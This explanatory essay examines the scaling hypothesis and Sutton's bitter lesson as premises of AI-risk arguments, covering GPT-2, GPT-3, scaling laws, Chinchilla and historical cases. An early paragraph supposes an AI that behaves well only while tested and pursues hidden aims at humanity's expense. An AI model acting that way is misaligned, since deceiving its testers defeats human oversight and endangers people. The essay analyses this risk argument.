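# The scaling hypothesis and the bitter lesson as premises of the case for AI risk

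## Language models, training loss, and what GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a passage continues by assigning a probability to each possible next word. In 2019 and 2020 the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI presented two such models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which could answer questions, translate between languages and, in GPT-3's case, add three-digit numbers. OpenAI's researchers had made the models large and trained them to predict a great deal of text, but had not programmed or trained them to do these tasks. They could not explain the abilities that resulted. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, conceded that "its decisions are not easily interpretable" and that how the model picks up a new task remained an open question.

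These results fit two general claims about AI. The *scaling hypothesis* is the claim that ever more general abilities emerge from training simple, scalable networks with more computing power and data. The *bitter lesson*, named after a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that in the long run, general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods built on human knowledge.

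Many writers who fear a catastrophe from AI build on both claims. If ability comes from scale, they argue, dangerously capable AI could arrive soon, because companies need money, chips and data but no further scientific breakthrough. Because training produces ability without anyone working out how the trained system does what it does, its makers cannot say what computation inside it produces its behaviour. They would then struggle to tell a system that shares their aims from one that only behaves well while people are testing it. A system with other aims might pursue them at humanity's expense if it were better than people at planning, persuasion or breaking into computers, and it might be too late to stop it by the time its behaviour revealed those aims.

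GPT-2 and GPT-3 are long obsolete. As of December 2026, the strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### How a language model learns

A modern language model is a neural network, which amounts to a very long series of multiplications and additions. Software cuts text into *tokens*, which are common words or fragments of words, and converts them into numbers for the network. A GPT-3 token averages about 0.7 of a word. The network's output depends on its *parameters*, the adjustable numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. At each position in a text, the network gives every token in its vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2) a probability of coming next.

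Training needs a measure of how wrong those probabilities are, and the usual one is the *loss*. Take the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next, take its natural logarithm, reverse the sign, and average over the text:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. Suppose a model predicts two words, giving the right word a probability of 0.5 the first time and 0.25 the second. The logarithms are −0.693 and −1.386, so the loss is (0.693 + 1.386) / 2 = 1.04. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, here about 2.83, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.83 equally likely words. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, but no real model reaches this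 because people do not write predictably enough.

The parameters start out as random numbers, so the first predictions are useless. *Gradient descent* improves them without a person deciding what any parameter should represent. The training program runs a batch of text through the network, computes the loss, and works out for every parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower that loss, and by how much. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next batch. GPT-3's batches grew to 3.2 million tokens and its training run covered 300 billion, so its parameters were adjusted roughly 100,000 times.

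*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Brown and colleagues estimated it at about 6 operations per parameter per token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and working out the adjustments to the parameters takes about four more operations. For GPT-3 that gives 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The more common way to write this figure is 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which means that a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 3,640 days, or nearly ten years.

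This first stage, learning to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, is *pretraining*. It doesn't need people to label examples, because the corpus already contains the correct next word. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) stresses the importance of this, since earlier forms of pretraining relied on hand-labelled examples and were limited in practice by the cost of labelling. *Post-training* is everything developers do to a model afterwards, nowadays mainly reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Around 2018 the usual second step was *fine-tuning*, further gradient descent on thousands of labelled examples of a single task, which researchers had to repeat for each new task. OpenAI ran its main tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3 without a second step, so the abilities the models showed in those tests came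 from learning to predict text.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. Its researchers had collected 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages by following links that Reddit users had rated well. They trained four models on this text, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and named the largest GPT-2.

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) explained in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* why they expected such a model to do more than continue sentences. Ordinary web pages contain tasks together with their solutions. One page in the collection quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and finds the French, "parfum", somewhat better. A model that gives "parfum" a high probability at that point has, in a small way, translated a word. They speculated that a network with enough parameters and enough pages of this kind would learn to carry out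 the tasks because doing so lowers the loss.

To give GPT-2 a task, the researchers only had to write an input whose natural continuation was the solution. For a summary, they pasted in a news article and added "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read". On a test of questions about a document, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100, matching or beating three of four comparison systems that had trained on more than 127,000 example questions and answers. People score 89. In translation from French, it scored 11.5 on BLEU, a standard measure that runs to 100, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. The result was poor, but it surprised the researchers because they had deliberately filtered out pages in other languages, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French.

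GPT-2 was weak on other tasks. It answered 4.1 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, and its summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. Radford and colleagues judged its performance "still far from use-able" for practical purposes. The more suggestive finding was that performance improved with size. The four models had the same design and training text, and differed mainly in size. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, perplexity fell from 35.1 in the smallest model to 15.6, 10.9 and 8.6 in the successively larger ones.

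OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), also drew attention because the lab withheld the full model, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released larger and larger versions over the year, ending with the full model, which ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) reported in early November.

### GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The design was nearly the same. Brown and colleagues changed how some layers of the network draw on earlier tokens and doubled the length of text the model can take in at once, to 2,048 tokens, but otherwise they just made the model larger. They also trained seven smaller versions on the same 300 billion tokens, which let them compare sizes directly. Across all eight sizes, the loss kept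 falling as the models grew and stayed close to the curve that earlier work at OpenAI had fitted to smaller models.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners," the GPT-3 paper, tested each model in three ways. In a *zero-shot* test, the model received only a plain-language instruction, such as a request to translate a sentence into French. In a *one-shot* test, it also received one worked example. In a *few-shot* test, it received as many worked examples as would fit in its input, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case to complete. The model's parameters stayed fixed in all three tests, and the examples were only part of the text it had to continue.

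The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the eight model sizes. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions that the models had to answer without looking anything up.

| Parameters | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | TriviaQA, zero-shot | TriviaQA, few-shot | LAMBADA, zero-shot | LAMBADA, few-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125 million | 2.6 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 42.7 | 22.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 27.5 | 19.7 | 32.1 | 63.6 | 57.0 |
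| 13 billion | 268 | 41.8 | 57.5 | 72.5 | 81.3 |
| 175 billion | 3,640 | 64.3 | 71.2 | 76.2 | 86.4 |

On TriviaQA, scores rose steadily with model size, and the largest model's 71.2 percent beat systems fine-tuned for the task. On LAMBADA, the worked examples show that the answer is always exactly one word, the last of the passage. Including them cut the smallest model's score by about half but raised the largest model's by ten points. Size therefore affected how well a model could use examples as well as how much it knew.

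Arithmetic improved much less evenly. With examples in its input, the largest model got every two-digit addition right, 80.2 percent of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit additions. The 13-billion-parameter model managed two-digit addition and subtraction only half the time and every other operation less than 10 percent of the time. The largest model is 13 times the size of that one, with no model between them, so part of the apparent jump may come from the gap in size. Some evidence suggests that GPT-3 had not simply memorised the sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17, and the wrong answers looked like failed calculation, such as a forgotten carry.

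Memorisation was a wider worry, because a bug in the researchers' filter had left parts of some tests in the training text. When they scored the models again on examples with no detectable overlap, most results barely changed, though they flagged two tests as doubtful. GPT-3 also did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and no version could reverse the letters of a word. The researchers expected prediction alone to run into limits eventually, and suggested adding reinforcement learning, human feedback and images.

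### In-context learning

In the one-shot and few-shot tests, a model picks up a task from its input and performs it without gradient descent, which Brown and colleagues called *in-context learning*. Their clearest cases were artificial puzzles, such as recovering a word with a random punctuation mark or space inserted between each pair of letters. GPT-3 succeeded 8 percent of the time from an instruction alone, 45 percent after one example and 67 percent after a hundred. Such puzzles are unlikely to occur often on the web, and GPT-3 could rarely solve them without examples, so it does seem to have learned something from them.

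This surprised people because learning in a neural network had meant changing the parameters. Nobody had built in a second way to learn, but gradient descent on next-word prediction had apparently produced one as a by-product. Bommasani and colleagues went a little too far in calling it a property "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". Radford and colleagues had already prompted GPT-2 to translate by putting example pairs into its input, and the team behind GPT-3 built the larger model partly to test a hunch that the ability would grow with scale. Still, few foresaw how strong it would become. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), it was "mostly absent in the much smaller GPT-2".

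It was unclear how GPT-3 used the examples in its prompt. It might have learned a new task from them, or it might have used them only to identify a task it had already seen in pretraining. Brown and colleagues thought the truth varied from task to task. Translation must come from pretraining, since a few dozen sentence pairs are not enough to learn French, while the word puzzles looked more like fresh learning. They could plot how the ability grew across eight model sizes, but they could not describe the procedure the network was following.

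### The early reception

Some of the people best placed to appreciate GPT-3 were unimpressed. In late May 2020 nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger who had written a lot about GPT-2 and ran a chatbot based on it, dismissed GPT-3 as "just a bigger GPT-2". The benchmarks partly supported this view. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. BERT-Large, a fine-tuned model about 500 times smaller, scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0.

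In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern (2020) thought sceptics of GPT-3 were looking at the wrong numbers, and complained that its announcement had "sunk almost without a trace". Gwern argued that the standard benchmark scores gave readers no reason to expect what the model could do in use, and that the in-context learning results gave a reason only to readers who already considered in-context learning important.

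The public mood changed in July, once OpenAI let outsiders try GPT-3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon called the hype "way too much" and GPT-3 "just a very early glimpse" (*The Independent*, reprinted in Mind Matters, 2020). Rival labs reacted more slowly. In late October, five months after the GPT-3 paper came out, Gwern could find no comparable model from anyone else with more than 17 billion parameters, a size Microsoft had reached before GPT-3 appeared.

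## What scaling laws state and what they leave out

GPT-3's loss was close to a curve that OpenAI's researchers had drawn in advance. The curve was a *scaling law*, a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its number of parameters, the amount of training data or the compute used to train it. Scaling laws are the most precise evidence for the scaling hypothesis, but they are much narrower than the hypothesis because they give only an average error on text.

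### Power laws in data, size and compute

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had found the pattern a few years earlier. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), they measured how errors shrink as training data grows in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each field, they trained a leading network design on random subsets of the data, each about twice the size of the last. For every subset, they searched for the model size that did best on a separate set of examples. The experiments used about 50 years of processing time on graphics chips (GPUs), the hardware that does most AI training.

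In all four fields the results followed a power law:

error = k × (amount of data)^−b

This relationship is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, and the exponent b sets its steepness. Existing theory suggested that b should be 0.5 or 1, but the measured exponents usually lay between 0.07 and 0.35, and nobody could explain them. For models that predict words, b was about 0.066, so ten times the data reduced the loss by only 14 percent, compared with the 68 percent reduction that an exponent of 0.5 would have given.

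Hestness and colleagues also compared network designs and found that two quite different kinds of word-predicting network had almost the same exponent. A better design lowered the whole line without making it steeper. This suggests that a better design brings a one-off gain, while each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same proportion.

OpenAI's version, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), came out in January, four months before GPT-3. It studied the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, and added model size and compute to the factors it examined. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the largest training set was 23 billion tokens of web text. The parameter counts excluded embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers for the network, because the trends looked cleaner without them.

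Loss followed a power law in size, in data and in compute, as long as the other quantities were not holding the model back. For compute spent as efficiently as possible, the fit was

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a fitted constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a cut of about a tenth. The next tenfold increase cuts what is left by a tenth again. To halve the loss, a developer would need 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a million times as much. The fit held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the network's shape hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

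Kaplan and colleagues knew that loss could not keep falling at the same rate forever, since nobody can predict human writing perfectly. Their formulas also conflicted when extended far enough, because the compute law gave a lower loss than the data law allowed for the amount of text such a run would use. The two curves crossed at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, though either figure could be ten times too high or too low. They described this point as "many orders of magnitude away". Within months, GPT-3 had been trained using 3,640 petaflop/s-days, more than a third of that compute.

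"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Other labs did much the same. By early 2022, the largest model of this kind had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but was trained on slightly less text.

### The Chinchilla formula

That advice turned out to be wrong. At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best way of dividing a fixed amount of compute between size and data. They fitted the final loss with the formula

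L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for using a network of limited size, which would make mistakes even after perfect training. The third is the penalty for limited training, since the network sees only a sample of text and takes a limited number of steps. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. An E of 1.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 5.4.

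DeepMind already had a 280-billion-parameter model called Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text. The table shows the formula worked out for both models, with compute estimated as 6 × N × D.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
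| Compute (FLOP) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited training | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Nearly all of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little training text. Chinchilla's smaller size raised the loss by 0.031, and its extra training text lowered it by 0.088. Chinchilla did beat Gopher in practice. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0 and did better in 51 of them. It also took less compute to run.

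With compute fixed, a 1 percent increase in N means about a 1 percent decrease in D. The best split is where the effects of these two changes on the loss cancel, which happens when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. For Gopher the two sides are 0.018 and 0.070, so the model was far too large for its budget. For Chinchilla they are 0.028 and 0.046, which are closer but still unequal. By the Chinchilla paper's own formula, then, Chinchilla was also too large, and the best model for its budget would have had about 40 billion parameters. Two other methods in the same paper gave a best size close to Chinchilla's actual size.

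*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), from the research group Epoch AI, identifies two errors in the formula published by Hoffmann's team. The original fitting program stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the penalty for limited training data by about 13 percent. The Epoch researchers recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. They fitted the formula again and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

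The old constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, and the new ones imply about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla used. With the new constants, both sides of the balance condition come to about 0.028 for Chinchilla. The practical advice therefore still holds, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also judged it robust. However, the predicted losses become 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which halves the gap between them. Chinchilla's distance from the unavoidable loss shrinks from 0.25 to 0.16, so correcting the fitting error cut the formula's estimate of the remaining room for improvement by about a third.

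### What was wrong with the earlier law

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the optimal model size grows with compute C as C^0.73 and the training data as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at about the same rate, near C^0.5, so that ten times the compute should go into a model about three times as large, trained on about three times as much text. They attributed the difference partly to the *learning rate*, the size of the adjustments that gradient descent makes. Developers usually lower it gradually so that it is small by the end of training. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all runs, planned for about 130 billion tokens, and measured losses along the way. A run measured partway through has a higher loss than a run planned to end there, because its learning rate has not yet fallen as far. Most of the models Kaplan's team trained were also very small.

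Later work found more causes of the difference between the 2020 law and Chinchilla's. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) recovered a law close to the 2020 one by copying OpenAI's batch size, learning-rate schedule and way of counting parameters. But it concluded that gradually lowering the learning rate was not essential to Chinchilla's result. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) pointed to the 2020 law's omission of embedding parameters, which make up a large share of a small model.

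The two laws also differ in what their exponents measure. The 2020 formula has no E, so its exponent of 0.05 describes the fall in the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. The Chinchilla exponent describes only the removable part and is between 0.155 and 0.178, depending on which constants one uses. Ten times the compute removes about a third of the distance to E, which is already small for a model of Chinchilla's size. With the original constants, ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss from 1.94 to about 1.86, or 4 percent. The rule that tenfold compute cuts loss by a tenth describes the models of 2020 fairly well but overstates the improvement for larger ones.

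*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 ratio minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers building products often train a small model on far more text than the ratio prescribes, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Switching from the 2020 split to Chinchilla's still reaches the same loss with less training compute, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats as a gain in algorithmic efficiency.

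### Does reinforcement learning follow a similar law?

All these results concern pretraining, but developers now also put a great deal of compute into reinforcement learning. In typical training on mathematics, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct answers more likely. The usual measure is the pass rate, the share of answers that are correct. It can't exceed 1, so it can't keep improving by a constant proportion.

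Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, accordingly fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. (A and B here are unrelated to the constants in the Chinchilla formula.) With B = 2, close to the value for their best recipe, a run that reaches ten times C_mid has made about 99 percent of its eventual gain, so another tenfold increase in compute could add only about 1 percent of that gain.

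The largest test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and the second half followed it closely. This is encouraging, but the forecast covered only a doubling of compute, whereas the pretraining laws span many orders of magnitude. The 1,000 test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

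The ceiling depends on the recipe and the model, and is not a limit on reinforcement learning as such. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and outperformed the smaller one using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Some methods that led early in training fell behind later, which is a small-scale example of the bitter lesson.

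Work from 2026 leaves the shape of the curve unsettled. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-curve with a *log-linear* law, under which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. It fitted both to two training runs, then continued the runs to nearly twice the compute. The two curves were almost indistinguishable over the original range. Beyond it, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were good for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning, which matters because much of the appeal of the pretraining laws is that they hold across different kinds of text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which used chess as a test case, also chose a log-linear form because its runs were too short to locate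 a plateau. A log-linear law for a pass rate must eventually fail, since the rate cannot exceed 100%, so the two forms may describe different parts of the same curve.

Whether training appears to improve a model can depend on the measure. Cheng and colleagues found that, on several mathematics tests, training raised the share of problems the model solved in one attempt but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a puzzle called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, both shares rose.

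Whether game-playing performance scales predictably also depends on how it is measured. For *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained networks to play two video games and could not reliably extrapolate their average scores. They then compared networks in pairs on the same game levels, counted the higher score as a win, and converted the wins into Elo ratings, as used in chess. With each tenfold increase in compute, the ratings rose by about 240 points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, a network with ten times the compute would win roughly four contests in five. In one game, though, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting such laws in every environment. Reinforcement learning can scale predictably, but researchers must first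 find a suitable recipe and measure for each kind of task.

### The limits of the laws

Nobody has derived these laws from an accepted theory of how networks learn. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they lacked "a solid theoretical understanding" of any of them and that this made it hard to know when to trust them. Other formulas can fit similar data. The formula in *Skaling* (2026) combines model size and the amount of training data differently from Chinchilla's. When both formulas were fitted to a restricted set of runs, its error far outside the fitted range was about a sixth of Chinchilla's, but with the full set the two errors were nearly equal. A long straight line is good evidence that the next stretch will be straight too, but without a theory nobody can calculate where the trend will stop. Loss figures that OpenAI published in 2026 show no plateau, but they are arranged by date,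 and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, still wanted to see them plotted against compute.

The constants also depend on the training recipe and the kind of data. Changing how text is cut into tokens changes the loss, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that models need fewer tokens per parameter when the text is better. Somewhat reassuringly, when OpenAI's team tested its models on books and Wikipedia, the loss was higher than on web text but fell in parallel with it. The supply of text is a harder problem, because the formula does not cover repeated text. Chinchilla's training runs never went through their whole collection even once. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, about 150 times what Chinchilla used.

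The scaling laws are smooth in the logarithm of compute, which is their most awkward feature for the argument that dangerous AI is near. Each equal step along the curve takes ten times as much compute as the last, and the formulas contain no dates. How soon a developer can take the next step depends on budgets, chip production and better algorithms. A forecaster must add assumptions about all of these and specify what loss a dangerous system would need to reach. The laws can't supply that figure, because loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with planning an attack or writing a proof. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth change in the loss "can mask major qualitative improvements".

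The laws also don't describe what happens inside a network. The OpenAI team compared them to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its individual molecules. Similarly, a developer can use scaling laws to plan a training run and forecast its loss without knowing what computation the finished network will perform.

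## The scaling hypothesis and the bitter lesson: what each one claims

The scaling hypothesis and the bitter lesson are different kinds of claim, though people often treat them as one idea. The bitter lesson is a generalisation about which methods have worked best in the history of AI research, while the scaling hypothesis is a prediction about what larger networks will be able to do.

### Sutton's essay

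Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from four cases:

- In chess, the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by "massive, deep search", to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game.
- In Go, the same thing happened 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves.
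- In speech recognition, a competition in the 1970s pitted programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract against statistical methods that did far more computation. The statistical methods won, and neural networks later went further in the same direction.
- In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by people.

Sutton attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But if the price of computation halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after a decade. Sutton named two kinds of method that can keep using the extra computation. *Search* means trying out many possible courses of action and comparing where they lead, and *learning* means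 improving from data or experience. A program could combine these with human knowledge, but Sutton wrote that in practice time spent on one takes time from the other, researchers grow attached to their own approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

Sutton ends the essay by advising researchers to build in only methods of discovery, not their own ideas about space, objects or symmetry, because the world is too complex for such ideas to capture. He wanted "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A researcher who follows this advice need not know what the system has found, so the advice also bears on the opacity of AI systems.

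Sutton published the essay a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, but it doesn't mention language models. He recalled in a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that he had written versions of it at least a year earlier. He was drawing on his long experience of symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge down as explicit rules. Part of the idea was much older. In a 1976 essay, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec had blamed AI's slow progress on weak computers. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he forecast in 1998 that affordable machines would have the computing power of a lizard or mouse in the 2010s and of a person in the 2020s. Unlike Moravec's forecasts of how much computing power AI needs, Sutton's lesson is about which methods can make use of it.

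### Gwern's strong and weak hypotheses

Gwern's 2020 essay separates two versions of the scaling hypothesis. The strong version holds that researchers need to find one scalable network design that works on almost any kind of data. They can then simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks. Gwern compares this to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain.

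Gwern, an outsider to the lab, ascribed the weak version to DeepMind. On this view, researchers must still invent the equivalents of the brain's parts one by one before they can scale each part up. Both versions give compute a large role, but they differ over how many inventions remain. The conclusion that dangerous AI needs no further scientific breakthrough follows only from the strong version.

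The main evidence in *The Scaling Hypothesis* is what Gwern called the *blessings of scale*: problems that seem to need clever methods often go away when the network, data and compute all grow. For instance, networks trained on hundreds of levels of a video game learned those levels individually and got worse at other levels, but networks trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never seen.

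Gwern's tentative explanation was that a network learns the solution that takes up the least space. It can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would need, so memorising takes less space when there is little training text. Web text contains far too many sums to store, so the general procedure then takes less space.

Gwern had never been convinced by the argument that perfect prediction of text would require understanding, because it gave no reason to think that real training would get anywhere near perfect prediction. Getting close might have taken more text than exists, impossibly large networks or a completely different design. GPT-3 largely resolved this doubt, but Gwern still answered "I don't know" to the question of what larger models would learn. The strong hypothesis therefore didn't specify which abilities to expect at which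 size.

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern reported that "the curves have not bent" and made a series of predictions, later adding notes on how they had turned out. The prediction that neural networks would take over the analysis of tabular data was "largely true". Gwern's most important mistake was predicting, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to powerful models.

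Some of the predicted blessings of scale had not arrived either. Gwern had expected the largest vision models to become hard to fool with doctored images through size alone, but the note from 2025 reads "not yet proven". Models were also expected to keep learning while in use, without special methods. Gwern thought research still strongly supported this, but nobody was using it in practice.

### Three claims that people run together

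Discussions of scaling often mix three claims, each of which can be true without the other two: loss falls predictably with scale, more compute brings new abilities, and general methods beat built-in knowledge.

Loss can fall as forecast without a particular ability appearing. GPT-3's loss was close to the forecast, yet the model could not reverse the letters of a word. A single ability may have little effect on the average loss. In Gwern's example, a model that chose between "he" and "she" at random would have a loss less than 0.02 bits per character higher than one that always chose correctly. A forecast could therefore be accurate to within a few hundredths of a bit and still not show whether the model can handle pronouns.

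Predictable loss doesn't imply that general methods beat built-in knowledge either. Suppose building in expert knowledge has the same effect as the better network designs in the Baidu experiments, which lowered the whole line without changing its slope. The design with built-in knowledge would then have a lower loss by the same proportion at every size, and both designs would still follow a scaling law.

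Compute can also produce ability when neither of the other claims is true. Deep Blue used an enormous amount of computation to beat the world chess champion. It did very little learning, so there was no scaling law for its loss, and its engineers had built in a lot of chess knowledge.

General methods can succeed at tasks that don't involve predicting text. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese board game) and learned by playing against itself. Its success is good evidence for the bitter lesson but little evidence about whether larger language models will gain new abilities. A person can accept the bitter lesson and still expect other systems to overtake language models, as Sutton now does.

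### Do the historical cases fit?

Sutton's account of chess leaves out how much Deep Blue relied on expert knowledge. Deep Blue did search on a huge scale, evaluating about 200 million positions a second at its peak. But as the science writer Michael Nielsen points out in notes on Sutton's essay, it scored those positions using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One feature gave a rook about half the usual credit for an open file when the pawn blocking the file might leave it by capturing an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's builders considered this feature critical in the second game of the 1997 match. They based many others on expert analysis of games that the machine's predecessors had lost.

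Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid, which seems right. AlphaZero, which had no handmade features and played better than any person, later supported Sutton's view, but it came about two decades after Deep Blue. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue if someone had tried it in 1997. If so, a researcher who took Sutton's advice that year would have chosen the weaker approach. Nielsen objects that Sutton's claim is about what works "ultimately", which might mean in 5 years or in 100. This is a serious gap if the lesson is used to argue how soon dangerous AI will arrive.

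Computer vision is also a mixed case. The networks that took over the field in the 2010s relied on *convolution*, applying the same small filter at every position in an image. People built in this design, so a network that has learned to detect an ear in one corner can detect it anywhere. Sutton acknowledged this, writing that modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances".

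Later image models worked without convolution. Nottingham, in *the bitter lesson six years on*, cites the Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2020. It cuts an image into patches and learns how each patch relates to all the others. It achieved the best results of its day after training on more than 300 million images. Scale could therefore replace a built-in assumption, but only with resources that few laboratories had. Removing structure doesn't always work, even at scale. In 2022 Gwern thought that still simpler networks might replace transformers, but later noted that these networks had "remained distinctly inferior".

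AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2021 program for predicting protein shapes, fits the lesson less well. In a talk, Keivan (2026) listed the knowledge its designers built in. Its input relies on the fact that evolution reuses structures. When it updates its estimates of how pairs of a protein's building blocks relate, it enforces the triangle inequality, the rule that no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined. Its training penalises shapes in which atoms collide, and a final step adjusts the predicted shape to lower its physical energy.

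Physics has similar examples. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, a method for calculating the behaviour of subatomic particles on a grid. Cranmer says standard deep learning is nearly hopeless there but works when researchers build in the known symmetries. Without the symmetries, learning seems to take much more data and compute, perhaps exponentially more.

Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies mainly where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This narrower claim fits the record better than Sutton's sweeping version, since people can write equations for the geometry of a molecule but can't do the same for what makes a sentence sensible. It barely weakens the argument about AI risk, because nobody can write down equations for planning or persuasion either.

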